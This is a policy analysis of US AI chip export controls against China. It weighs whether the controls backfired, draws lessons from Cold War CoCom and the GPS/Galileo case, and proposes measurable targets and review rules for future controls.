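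Some of China's efforts to build up its chip industry before the first big round of chip controls in October 2022 may also have been responses to an earlier American control. The Diplomat's *China Boosts Semiconductor Subsidies as US Tightens Restrictions* (2023) describes a 2020 policy that exempted chip projects from corporate income tax for five years and halved the tax afterwards. In September 2022, Xi Jinping announced a new programme for self-reliance in critical technologies. Both came after the United States put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019.

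Subsidies also worked poorly while Chinese companies could still buy better foreign products. The state had supported Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment since 2014. Their machines still made up only 10 to 15 percent of China's market before the United States and its allies tightened their controls, according to CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. A chip factory won't risk its output on an unproven Chinese machine when it can buy a proven foreign one, and the controls took away the foreign option. This is the most convincing part of the backfire argument, because it explains how the controls created demand that subsidies had not.

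China has also come to dominate industries without the push of export controls. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* points out that the United States never restricted exports of the machines that make solar cells, yet China now leads the world in making both the cells and the machines. CSIS attributes China's slower progress in chipmaking equipment to the difficulty of the technology. If so, unrestricted sales of that equipment might have delayed Chinese competitors for a few years but would not have prevented them.

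### What money cannot buy

Investment speeds up an industry only if the money can buy what the industry needs. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) considers what would have happened if the Dutch government had let ASML sell EUV lithography machines to China. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC would have received its first in 2019 and probably bought many more. It might now be the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, after TSMC. If so, the equipment controls have slowed China's chip industry much more than they have sped it up.

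Even ITIF, which wants to sell China more chips, wants to keep restricting the most advanced chipmaking machines, because it considers it easier "to control the fishing rod than the fish". The two sides therefore disagree mainly about finished chips.

ITIF's main example of controls backfiring is Huawei's Ascend 910, which TSMC made in Taiwan in 2019. After American restrictions, Huawei moved production to mainland China and by 2022 was making a slightly better version there. But Huawei still relied on TSMC, and according to AI Frontiers, a shell company illegally obtained more than 2 million TSMC chips for it before the scheme ended in 2024. Part of Huawei's growth therefore came from evading the controls and is weak evidence of progress in Chinese manufacturing.

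Asia Society adds that switching to worse chips hurt Chinese companies badly because AI was growing explosively at the time. McGuire's forecast that Huawei's output would halve relative to Nvidia's between 2026 and 2027 supports this, since it suggests Huawei could fall further behind even while growing quickly.

AI Frontiers expresses less confidence that the costs reached Chinese AI models, whose progress it found had not seriously slowed by mid-2025. It also cites media reports that up to 80 percent of China's AI chips were unused, and suggests that the controls may have contributed. If state-owned companies took the controls as a sign that AI chips were important, some may have bought chips for political reasons and run them badly. AI Frontiers calls the evidence for this weak, but controls could raise investment this way without raising capability.

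### What American suppliers lose

The second half of the backfire argument is that American firms lose sales and can then afford less research. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, a study of thirty chip companies, seems to contradict this. The companies are American and allied firms from a stock index, so the study doesn't show whether Chinese firms did more research.

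Its author, Andreas Schumacher, read the companies' earnings calls to identify which companies the controls had affected, then compared research spending in the two years before and after. After the October 2022 controls, spending rose by 68 percent at affected companies and 27 percent at the others. After the 2019 restrictions on Huawei, it rose by about 30 percent in both groups.

Schumacher does not conclude that losing sales helps innovation. The companies affected in 2022 sold AI hardware, and demand for it was booming. The study shows that the controls did not stop these companies from spending more, but they might have spent even more without the controls. Firms outside the boom have less protection. A Federal Reserve Bank of New York study cited by Schumacher, which covered export controls in all industries since 1997, found lower share prices, profits and employment.

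Nvidia's results show how much the AI boom matters. ITIF puts the company's loss at $5.5 billion when the US government restricted the H20 chip in April 2025. But in the three months to October 2026, Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion, twice as much as a year earlier. Licensed chips for China made up 2 percent of that revenue, whereas all sales to China had made up about a fifth in the first year of the controls.

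The November 2026 rule on remote access could cost more. The investment bank Jefferies expects it to cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue next year by $44 billion to $62 billion, or 10 to 14 percent of that revenue at the latest quarter's pace, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, expects sales to other customers to make up for the loss.

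As CSIS's *Collateral Damage* explains, a firm that can't get a licence has to find another buyer. While chips are in short supply, Nvidia loses little because other buyers are waiting. If the shortage ends, each lost sale could leave a chip unsold, and ITIF's warning about research budgets would become much more serious.

### Did controls create China's open models?

Chinese developers may also have responded to the controls by sharing their work. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) studied activity on GitHub, a website where programmers publish code, around four American policy announcements between 2022 and 2024. They counted how often people copied AI projects into their own accounts, which is called forking. Weekly forks rose by 0.143 per project in the group the researchers associated with China and by 0.012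 in the group for the United States.

They could not see where the programmers were, so they guessed from the time of each fork, counting those made before about 6 p.m. as Chinese and later ones as American. If they used the universal time in GitHub's public records, the Chinese group would include the whole European working day and the American East Coast's morning. DeepSeek's release of its V3 model, less than four weeks after the December 2024 controls, may also have affected the results, since it would have given programmers a good reason to copy AI projects.

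Jin and colleagues describe their results as an association. Their account of Chinese policy also shows that official support for openness began before the controls. A 2015 strategy encouraged open collaboration, and the five-year plan published in 2021 made open-source software a national priority.

The controls still plausibly strengthened the trend. A company short of chips can't serve every user itself, but if it publishes its model's weights, users can run the model on their own chips. After 2022, Chinese researchers also shifted towards methods that save computing power, relative to American researchers. Alibaba released more than 100 open-weight models in one family in 2024.

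Chinese open-weight models have spread widely, whatever the cause. Jin and colleagues found that researchers in China and the United States used them at broadly similar rates. American patents almost never mention them, perhaps because companies' lawyers prefer not to. Asia Society accepts that Chinese models account for nearly 30 percent of the world's use of open models, but argues that a country short of chips will struggle to serve its models to the world. The shortage matters less when foreign users run the models on their own American chips.

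### Why China limits its own imports

Both sides cite China's reluctance to buy the American chips it is allowed to have. Washington approved H200 sales in January 2026, but Beijing restricted them to help Chinese chipmakers. By March, Nvidia had stopped making chips for China, according to Semafor's *Nvidia stops making China-bound AI chips* (2026).

Beijing relaxed its limits in July. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reported that companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek could buy some H200s if they explained how many they needed and why. The total might be less than 200,000 chips, which would provide under a quarter of the computing power Huawei expected to produce that year. Officials had worried about cybersecurity and hurting domestic chipmakers, but Chinese AI developers were running short of computing power. Analysts quoted in Feng's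 *Game-changer?* (2026) expected the relief to be temporary.

Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reported in August that China's state planning agency still had to approve every H200 purchase. When Nvidia stopped shipping the chips in November, it dropped them from its sales forecast, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

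Critics of the controls see Beijing's limits on buying Nvidia chips as proof that the controls backfired. For years after 2014, Beijing funded Chinese chipmakers but let AI companies buy as many Nvidia chips as they liked. It began to discourage purchases only after Washington had shown that it could cut off the supply. Supporters argue that the limits prove China would protect Huawei whatever Washington did, so selling China more chips would not keep it dependent on them.

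The timing fits the critics' account of how the policy began, although Huawei's chips also became good enough to be worth protecting in those years. The supporters have the better argument about what to do now. If Beijing admits only enough American chips to cover what Huawei can't supply, looser American rules won't restore Nvidia's old position and would mostly let Beijing decide how many chips Chinese developers get. Asia Society also warns that American chips would free Huawei's chips for export.

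### Allies and the lesson of GPS

Allies can react to American controls as rivals do. Until May 2000, the United States deliberately degraded the GPS signal available to civilians, so that a receiver could be wrong by about 100 metres, while the American armed forces used an accurate signal. President Clinton then ended the practice, and civilian errors fell to between 10 and 20 metres.

European governments approved their own satellite system, Galileo, two years later. They wanted contracts for European industry, and they knew that the American military still controlled GPS and could degrade it again. In 2007 the United States announced that its next generation of GPS satellites would lack this ability. Europe still kept building Galileo, which began its first services in December 2016, more than 14 years after its approval.

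The motive for an alternative therefore remained after the restriction was removed, but the alternative took a long time to arrive. Similarly, India approved a regional navigation system in 2006 and took ten years to complete the set of satellites. Failed atomic clocks have troubled the system since.

The June 2026 shutdown of Anthropic's two models lasted only 18 days, but it gave European politicians a concrete reason to demand models of their own. Many of the plans they pointed to predate the shutdown, so they can't be a response to it. The European Commission proposed in February 2025 to raise €20 billion for several AI "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. ASML invested €1.3 billion in the French developer Mistral in September 2025, and India approved its national AI programme in March 2024. Some of these efforts may reflect earlier American policy. As ITIF notes,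 the AI diffusion rule of January 2025 would have capped chip sales to 120 countries, including India and Israel.

Working capacity is much smaller than planned capacity. Germany's Jupiter, which opened in 2025 as Europe's most powerful supercomputer, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips and roughly 2 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2. Scientists in many fields share Jupiter. India had gathered about 38,000 chips for its programme by late 2025, spread across several providers. A data centre that a government ordered because of the June shutdown would probably not be running yet.

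Most of this hardware is also American. A French or Indian model running on Nvidia chips protects its users if an American AI company withdraws its service, but not if the US government restricts the next generation of chips. A Chinese open-weight model is often the quickest option for a business that needs a replacement within a week. The US government could therefore lose influence over its allies' choice of model long before any of them builds a serious competitor.

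### Which years matter most?

The controls can leave China weaker for several years but stronger afterwards. As a made-up example, suppose China would stop needing American chips in 2034 with the controls and in 2040 without them.

| When the most important AI advances come | Effect of the controls on the American position |
|---|---|
| Before 2034 | Better, because China has fewer chips |
| 2034 to 2040 | Worse, because Washington could otherwise still have cut China off |
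| After 2040 | Little difference |

The controls are worthwhile if

P₁ × G > P₂ × L

where P₁ is the chance that the decisive advances come before 2034, G is what the United States gains in that case, P₂ is the chance that they come between 2034 and 2040, and L is what it loses then. If P₁ is 60 percent and P₂ is 20 percent, the controls are worthwhile unless the loss would be more than three times the gain. If P₁ is 20 percent and P₂ is 40 percent, the gain has to be at least twice the loss.

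Supporters and critics often have different periods in mind. Asia Society writes about a current "critical window". *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* concludes that export controls have rarely stopped technology from spreading in the long run, and recommends investing in innovation instead. Both claims can be true. Someone who expects AI to transform military and economic power by 2030 can accept that the controls help Huawei, because Huawei would be strongest too late to affect the outcome. A strong Chinese industry in 2036 should be a much greater worry for people who expect slow progress over decades.

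When China becomes self-sufficient in chips also depends on the type of control. Restricting chip sales probably brings that date closer by giving Chinese manufacturers more customers, while restricting EUV machines probably delays it because manufacturers need them to make the best chips. If the two controls together move the date from 2040 to 2045, the United States is never worse off than it would have been without them.

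There may also be no single decisive advance. If AI matters because it steadily raises productivity, every year of American advantage is worth something, including the later ones. But if an early lead lets a country build better AI faster, a few months gained now could be worth more than several years of influence later.

The case against imposing the controls in 2022 was stronger than the case for lifting them is today. Washington could then have kept allowing chip sales and saved the threat of a cut-off for a crisis. Chinese companies and officials have since learned to plan for a cut-off. As with Galileo, they are unlikely to abandon their alternative just because the restriction ends. Lifting the controls would therefore give China more computing power now without restoring much of its old dependence.

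## How can a government set targets that can be tested?

The United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc for 45 years without agreeing on how to tell whether the restrictions worked. They coordinated these controls through CoCom, a committee they founded in 1949. *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, by Galeev and Sastry, says of CoCom that "for all intents and purposes, it worked", but later treats its results as mixed. Without an agreed test of success, both judgements are defensible.

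### Lead time as the aim

*An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), usually called the Bucy report, tried to define the aim of export controls more clearly. It came from a task force of the Pentagon's Defense Science Board, chaired by Fred Bucy, an executive at the chipmaker Texas Instruments. The report argued that controls should preserve lead time, meaning how far the United States was ahead of a rival. It called lead time "extremely perishable", because a country that is behind benefits from both its own work and ideas that spread from the leader.

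The task force judged a rival by what its factories could already make and how fast they were improving. If both countries were improving the same technology step by step, it expected the gap to narrow whatever the United States did. In that case, it would allow a sale once the technology was worth little to the buyer. If the United States had made a breakthrough, the task force would refuse to export anything essential to it.

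Bucy's group worried much more about manufacturing know-how than about finished products. It ranked 17 ways of transferring technology, with whole factories at the top and ordinary product sales near the bottom. AI chips fit this ranking badly, because a buyer can use them to train a model without knowing how to make them. But the group also wanted officials to judge products by what they let the buyer do, a test that would cover AI chips.

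Its most useful proposal for AI controls was that the Pentagon should state, for each important technology, what controls could achieve over a set period and which events would make it retreat to a fall-back position.

Officials found the Bucy criteria hard to apply. In 1987 a National Academies panel reviewed the whole system and, in *Findings and Key Judgments of the Panel*, called the criteria sound in theory but not always useful in practice. The panel tried to write better ones, gave up, and recommended restricting only technologies with an obvious military use.

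### What CoCom achieved, and at what cost

The summary of the National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest* put the Soviet Union 5 to 10 years behind the West in most technology with both civilian and military uses. It also concluded that controls had made Soviet acquisition slower and more expensive. Soviet documents obtained by French intelligence showed that Moscow had set aside the equivalent of well over $1 billion to acquire Western technology in 1980 alone. According to the same documents, Moscow's acquisition programme had met more than 3,500 requests in five years, so the higher price didn't stop it from getting a lot of that technology.

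The controls did not necessarily cause all of the 5 to 10 year lag. The panel doubted that an influx of Western technology would let the Soviet bloc close much of the gap. *Soviet Technology Transfer* (Goodman, 1979) describes how the Soviet Union and its allies copied the design of IBM's System/360 computers, announced in 1964, but could not exhibit most of their own range until 1973. Even then, replacing a faulty part could take a year, and one institute in Uzbekistan ran its computer for three hours a day instead of the planned fifteen. Galeev and Sastry add that Soviet ministries and factories often bid against each other for the same smuggled machine.

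A Hoover Institution research review found no substantial evidence that American controls had significantly limited Soviet technology, and blamed the planned economy for its weaknesses. *Minding the Gap* (Cappiello, 2010), a master's thesis in history, gives the controls a larger role, but attributes part of their effect to Western governments loosening them. Within months of the US government allowing some computer production licences for Eastern Europe, Soviet leaders moved money from their own computer research to buying and copying Western machines, and after that they could only follow the West.

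If Cappiello is right, an official who expected looser controls to shrink the gap would have been wrong about the direction. The Soviet case is also a poor guide to China, whose companies use foreign technology very well. *Selling the Russians the Rope?* treats this ability to absorb and build on imports as the most important long-run question.

Estimates of the cost to Western firms were just as disputed. Finan, in *Estimate of Direct Economic Costs Associated with U.S. National Security Controls*, calculated for the panel that the controls cost the American economy 188,000 jobs and $9.3 billion in 1985, including $7.3 billion in lost export sales. The Congressional Research Service (2000) explains that lost sales usually overstate the economic loss, because the workers and factories can make something else. It estimated the annual loss in the late 1990s at between $500 million and $14 billion.

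In the panel's survey of 170 American companies, 52 percent reported losing sales mainly because of the controls. Richard Perle, the assistant defense secretary who favoured strict controls, dismissed the panel as "a group of largely interested parties", since it included executives from Hewlett-Packard and General Electric. The Pentagon also had an interest, because it was defending its own policy. According to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*, the Pentagon estimated that access to the restricted technology would save the Soviet military $500 million to $1 billion a year, and that matching the resulting advances would cost the United States $7.3 billion to $14.6 billion. Both American figures are exactly 14.6 times the Soviet ones, so the result depends heavily on that multiplier. The panel said the Pentagon had refused to supply the data behind it.

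Poor record-keeping made these disputes worse. *Export Controls*, a 1979 report by Congress's auditors at GAO, criticised "delay, uncertainty, and lack of accountability" in licensing. In 1987 the National Academies panel found that the government could not accurately total the value of goods shipped under its licences, partly because the control list and the trade statistics used different categories. AI chips have a similar problem today, because the customs category used to look for smuggled servers also includes ordinary servers. Giving controlled servers their own customs code would be a cheap improvement.

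### What officials have promised for AI

In a speech in September 2022, Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said the United States had previously tried to stay only "a couple of generations ahead" in key technologies. In fields such as advanced chips, he said, it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". The older aim could at least be tested by counting generations of chips, whereas officials can claim to have met the newer one with any lead, however small, by describing it as the largest possible.

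The slogan that followed, "small yard, high fence", meant strict controls on a few technologies. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said in June 2024 that the fence could never be too high but the yard could become too large, without saying how large was too large. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Re-Balancing the Strategy of Tech Containment* describes the core of the policy as buying time to rebuild American chipmaking and strengthen Taiwan's defences. If that is right, a better test would be whether Washington finishes those jobs in the time it gains.

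The rules contain many more numbers than the speeches do, such as the cap on chip shipments to China that BIS set in January 2026 and its November threshold for foreign data centres. These numbers define what companies may do, but they don't specify how much compute China should have by a given date if the rules work.

BIS did state one intended outcome in January, which was to ensure that China's advanced computing capabilities would not exceed those of the United States. Since the United States has roughly seven times as much AI compute, China could increase its own fivefold and BIS could still meet that goal. None of these statements appears to include a condition for lifting the controls. The June order against Anthropic's models applied "until further notice".

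If a government does not choose a test in advance, an official can later pick one that shows either success or failure. In July 2025, for example, AI Frontiers judged the controls by three measures. It found that they had not seriously slowed the development of Chinese models, but had severely restricted Chinese chipmaking and kept Chinese hardware almost entirely out of foreign data centres. The only known foreign deal was for 3,000 Huawei chips in Malaysia, and the Malaysian government retracted it.

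### The parts of a testable target

A target that can fail needs eight parts:

- **Actor:** the people or organisations the control should affect, such as Chinese AI developers rather than "adversaries".
- **Capability:** what the control should keep from them or make harder to get.
- **Indicator:** the number that officials will measure, and who will measure it.
- **Baseline:** what that number would probably be without the control.
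- **Threshold:** the value that counts as success.
- **Deadline:** the date on which someone checks.
- **Acceptable cost:** the most that the control may cost companies, allies and harmless users.
- **Failure:** the result that would make officials admit that the control had missed its target.

The baseline is the hardest part, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the control. Before the control starts, a government can ask independent forecasters to predict the indicator both with and without it. The government can later check only the prediction for the policy it adopts. If that prediction is badly wrong, there is little reason to trust the other.

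The table gives one possible target for each of the five aims. The numbers are illustrations, though some draw on estimates from earlier sections.

| Aim | Target | Expected without the control | Acceptable cost | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise cost | Chinese buyers pay at least twice the US price for Nvidia's best server in 2027 | About the US price | $50 million in extra enforcement | Completed sales average less than twice the US price |
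| Limit scale | Chinese companies get under 10% of the AI compute sold worldwide in 2027, including rented chips | 15 to 20% | $20 billion in sales that US firms can't replace | Even the low estimate is 10% or more |
| Delay | No Chinese model matches the best US model of January 2027 on private tests before October 2027 | A match in July 2027 | Allied buyers wait up to 30 days for a chip licence | A match before October |
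| Preserve visibility | By December 2027, BIS has confirmed the location of 90% of exported compute within the past 90 days | Little beyond the delivery address | 1% of the price of each chip | Under 90%, or inspectors miss most test removals |
| Keep out the most dangerous users | In 2027, fewer than 5 of 100 undercover testers get a model's restricted hacking abilities | All 100 get them | 1% of legitimate applicants wrongly rejected | 5 or more get them |

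Meeting some of these targets would prove more than meeting others. If a Chinese model matched the American one in August, the control would have missed its delay target. If none did until November, the control might have caused the delay, or the Chinese developer might have run short of money.

The undercover test gives a much clearer result. If none of the 100 testers gets in, officials can be 95 percent confident that the true success rate for people like them is below about 3 percent. But a foreign intelligence agency may be better at deception than the testers.

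### Testing one target

Suppose the US government had promised to keep smuggled chips below 10 percent of China's compute:

smuggled share = smuggled compute ÷ (smuggled compute + all other compute in China)

At the end of 2025, legal imports and Chinese-designed chips came to about 1.36 million H100-equivalents. Epoch's central estimate for smuggled chips was 660,000, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The smuggled share was therefore probably about 33 percent, with a range of 18 to 54 percent. The highest estimate of smuggled chips is more than five times the lowest, but even the lowest puts the share above 10 percent, so the government would have missed this target.

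The target is badly designed, though, because old smuggled chips keep counting against it. Even if smuggling had stopped on 1 January 2026, the smuggled share would not fall to 10 percent until China had about 5.9 million H100-equivalents from other sources. A fairer target would cover only the compute that arrives in a given year.

An annual target can be impossible to judge. Suppose China gets 1.5 million H100-equivalents from other sources in a year, and the smuggling estimate for that year is as uncertain, in proportion, as Epoch's:

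| Central estimate of smuggled compute | Range | Smuggled share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 22,000 to 121,000 | 1 to 7% | Met |
| 130,000 | 57,000 to 315,000 | 4 to 17% | Undecided |
| 200,000 | 88,000 to 485,000 | 6 to 24% | Undecided |
| 500,000 | 220,000 to 1.2 million | 13 to 45% | Missed |

If the central estimate is between about 70,000 and 380,000, no one can tell whether the government has succeeded or failed. Smuggling could fall by four-fifths and still be within that range.

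Better data on detection would help most. Suppose investigators confirm 45,000 smuggled H100-equivalents that year. If they could be catching anywhere from 10 to 80 percent of smuggling, the true total could be between 56,000 and 450,000, or 4 to 23 percent of the year's new compute. If officials then stage 100 test diversions and investigators catch 40, the detection rate is probably between 30 and 50 percent, which puts the smuggled share at 6 to 9 percent and means the government has met its target.

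Twenty staged diversions would be too few. If investigators caught eight, the detection rate would still be 40 percent, but the smuggled share could be anywhere from 5 to 12 percent. The staged cases would also have to include some large ones, because two cases account for almost 90 percent of the chips in Epoch's collection. An agency that catches most small smugglers could still miss most of the chips if one big ring escapes detection.

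### How people can game a target

The government could also meet the 10 percent target by letting China have more chips. With 200,000 smuggled H100-equivalents and 1.5 million from other sources, the smuggled share is 12 percent. If BIS licensed another 600,000 and they all arrived, the share would fall to 9 percent, even though smuggling hadn't changed and China had about a third more compute. A limit on the number of smuggled chips would avoid this problem.

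Averages can hide failures too. In 1985 the government had reduced its average processing time for licences, but about 6,000 of roughly 122,600 applications, or 5 percent, still took more than 100 days. Bucy's task force suggested answering 90 percent of licence requests within 10 days and another 8 percent within two months. An office could meet such a goal by rushing the easy cases, or by returning difficult applications as incomplete and restarting the clock.

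Officials can also choose the source that makes their results look best. AI Frontiers reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Congress Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025. Epoch later put the figure at about 800,000. Part of the difference may come from how the two counts treat chips containing parts that TSMC made earlier. But a department that sets a target for Huawei's output should not be free to choose between them after the deadline.

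The restricted actors can also distort results. A Chinese developer could finish a model in September and release it in November, which would make a missed delay target look like a success. An American company can have a similar effect by withholding its best model, since Chinese developers then can't distill it.

A government can make its targets harder to game by fixing the measurement method in advance and having someone outside BIS apply it. It should also publish a second number that would reveal the easiest way of gaming each target. For smuggling, that could be China's total compute, and for licensing speed, the number of applications that officials returned.

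Targets can conflict. If BIS refused every licence for foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies, it would move closer to its target for scale but further from its target for visibility. Each control therefore needs one main aim and limits on how far it may set back the others. For example, BIS could try to reduce Chinese companies' rented compute as far as possible while keeping at least a third of their total compute with suppliers it can question.

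### When to tighten, loosen or end a control

In a 1985 amendment, Congress required the Commerce Department to stop controlling a product if the Soviet bloc could get it from countries outside CoCom, unless the government cut off that supply within 18 months. Even supporters of strict controls accepted the principle. The Heritage Foundation's *A Need for Tighter Controls on High Tech Exports* says that continuing to control a product serves no purpose once truly comparable goods are available and nobody can stop the supply.

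The law had almost no effect. In four years, Commerce's foreign availability office and its predecessor completed 20 assessments, only three of which led to preliminary decisions to remove a control. The law set no deadline for Commerce's assessments, and the Pentagon had in effect gained a veto. A removal condition therefore also needs a date for the decision and one person responsible for making it.

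The 18-month wait would also be too long for many AI controls. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, it falls about fifteenfold in 18 months. A yearly review with shorter deadlines could follow these rules:

| Finding | Decision |
|---|---|
| Target missed, and the government can close the route responsible at an acceptable cost | Tighten |
| Target missed, and it can't | Move to the fall-back aim, or end the control |
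| Target met at an acceptable cost | Keep |
| Target met, but the cost is too high | Loosen |
| Result undecided | Keep for one year and improve the measurements |
| Undecided a second time | End, unless officials make a new case |
| The actor can get a comparable substitute in the amount it needs | End within six months, unless the government cuts off the supply |

The words "in the amount it needs" matter because Huawei sells AI chips but can't yet make enough to replace Nvidia's, so its existence alone would not end the controls on chip sales. If Anthropic was right that every other model it tried could produce the same demonstration attack, the June order's original justification would have failed this test immediately. An emergency order like that also needs a review within days rather than months.

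A government can't take back chips or model weights once it has released them. This is a good reason to loosen controls in stages, for instance by licensing 50,000 chips and checking where they went before licensing more. But tightening is also hard to undo, because Chinese buyers now plan for the next cut-off. This weakens the argument that a government should need stronger evidence to loosen a control than to tighten one.

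Another objection is that the other side can exploit published conditions. Beijing could exaggerate Huawei's output to get the controls lifted, or smugglers could learn which routes inspectors measure least accurately. A government can keep those details secret and still commit itself by giving them to congressional committees and auditors in advance. It would lose some public accountability, but the committees and auditors would know if it changed the test.

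The review should also question the reason for the control. As the International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* explains, the case for chip controls is stronger if AI transforms the world within two or three years than if that takes a decade or more. A government that justifies its controls by expecting decisive advances before 2030 should write that date down. If the advances haven't come by then, it needs a new reason to keep the controls, even if it has met every other target.
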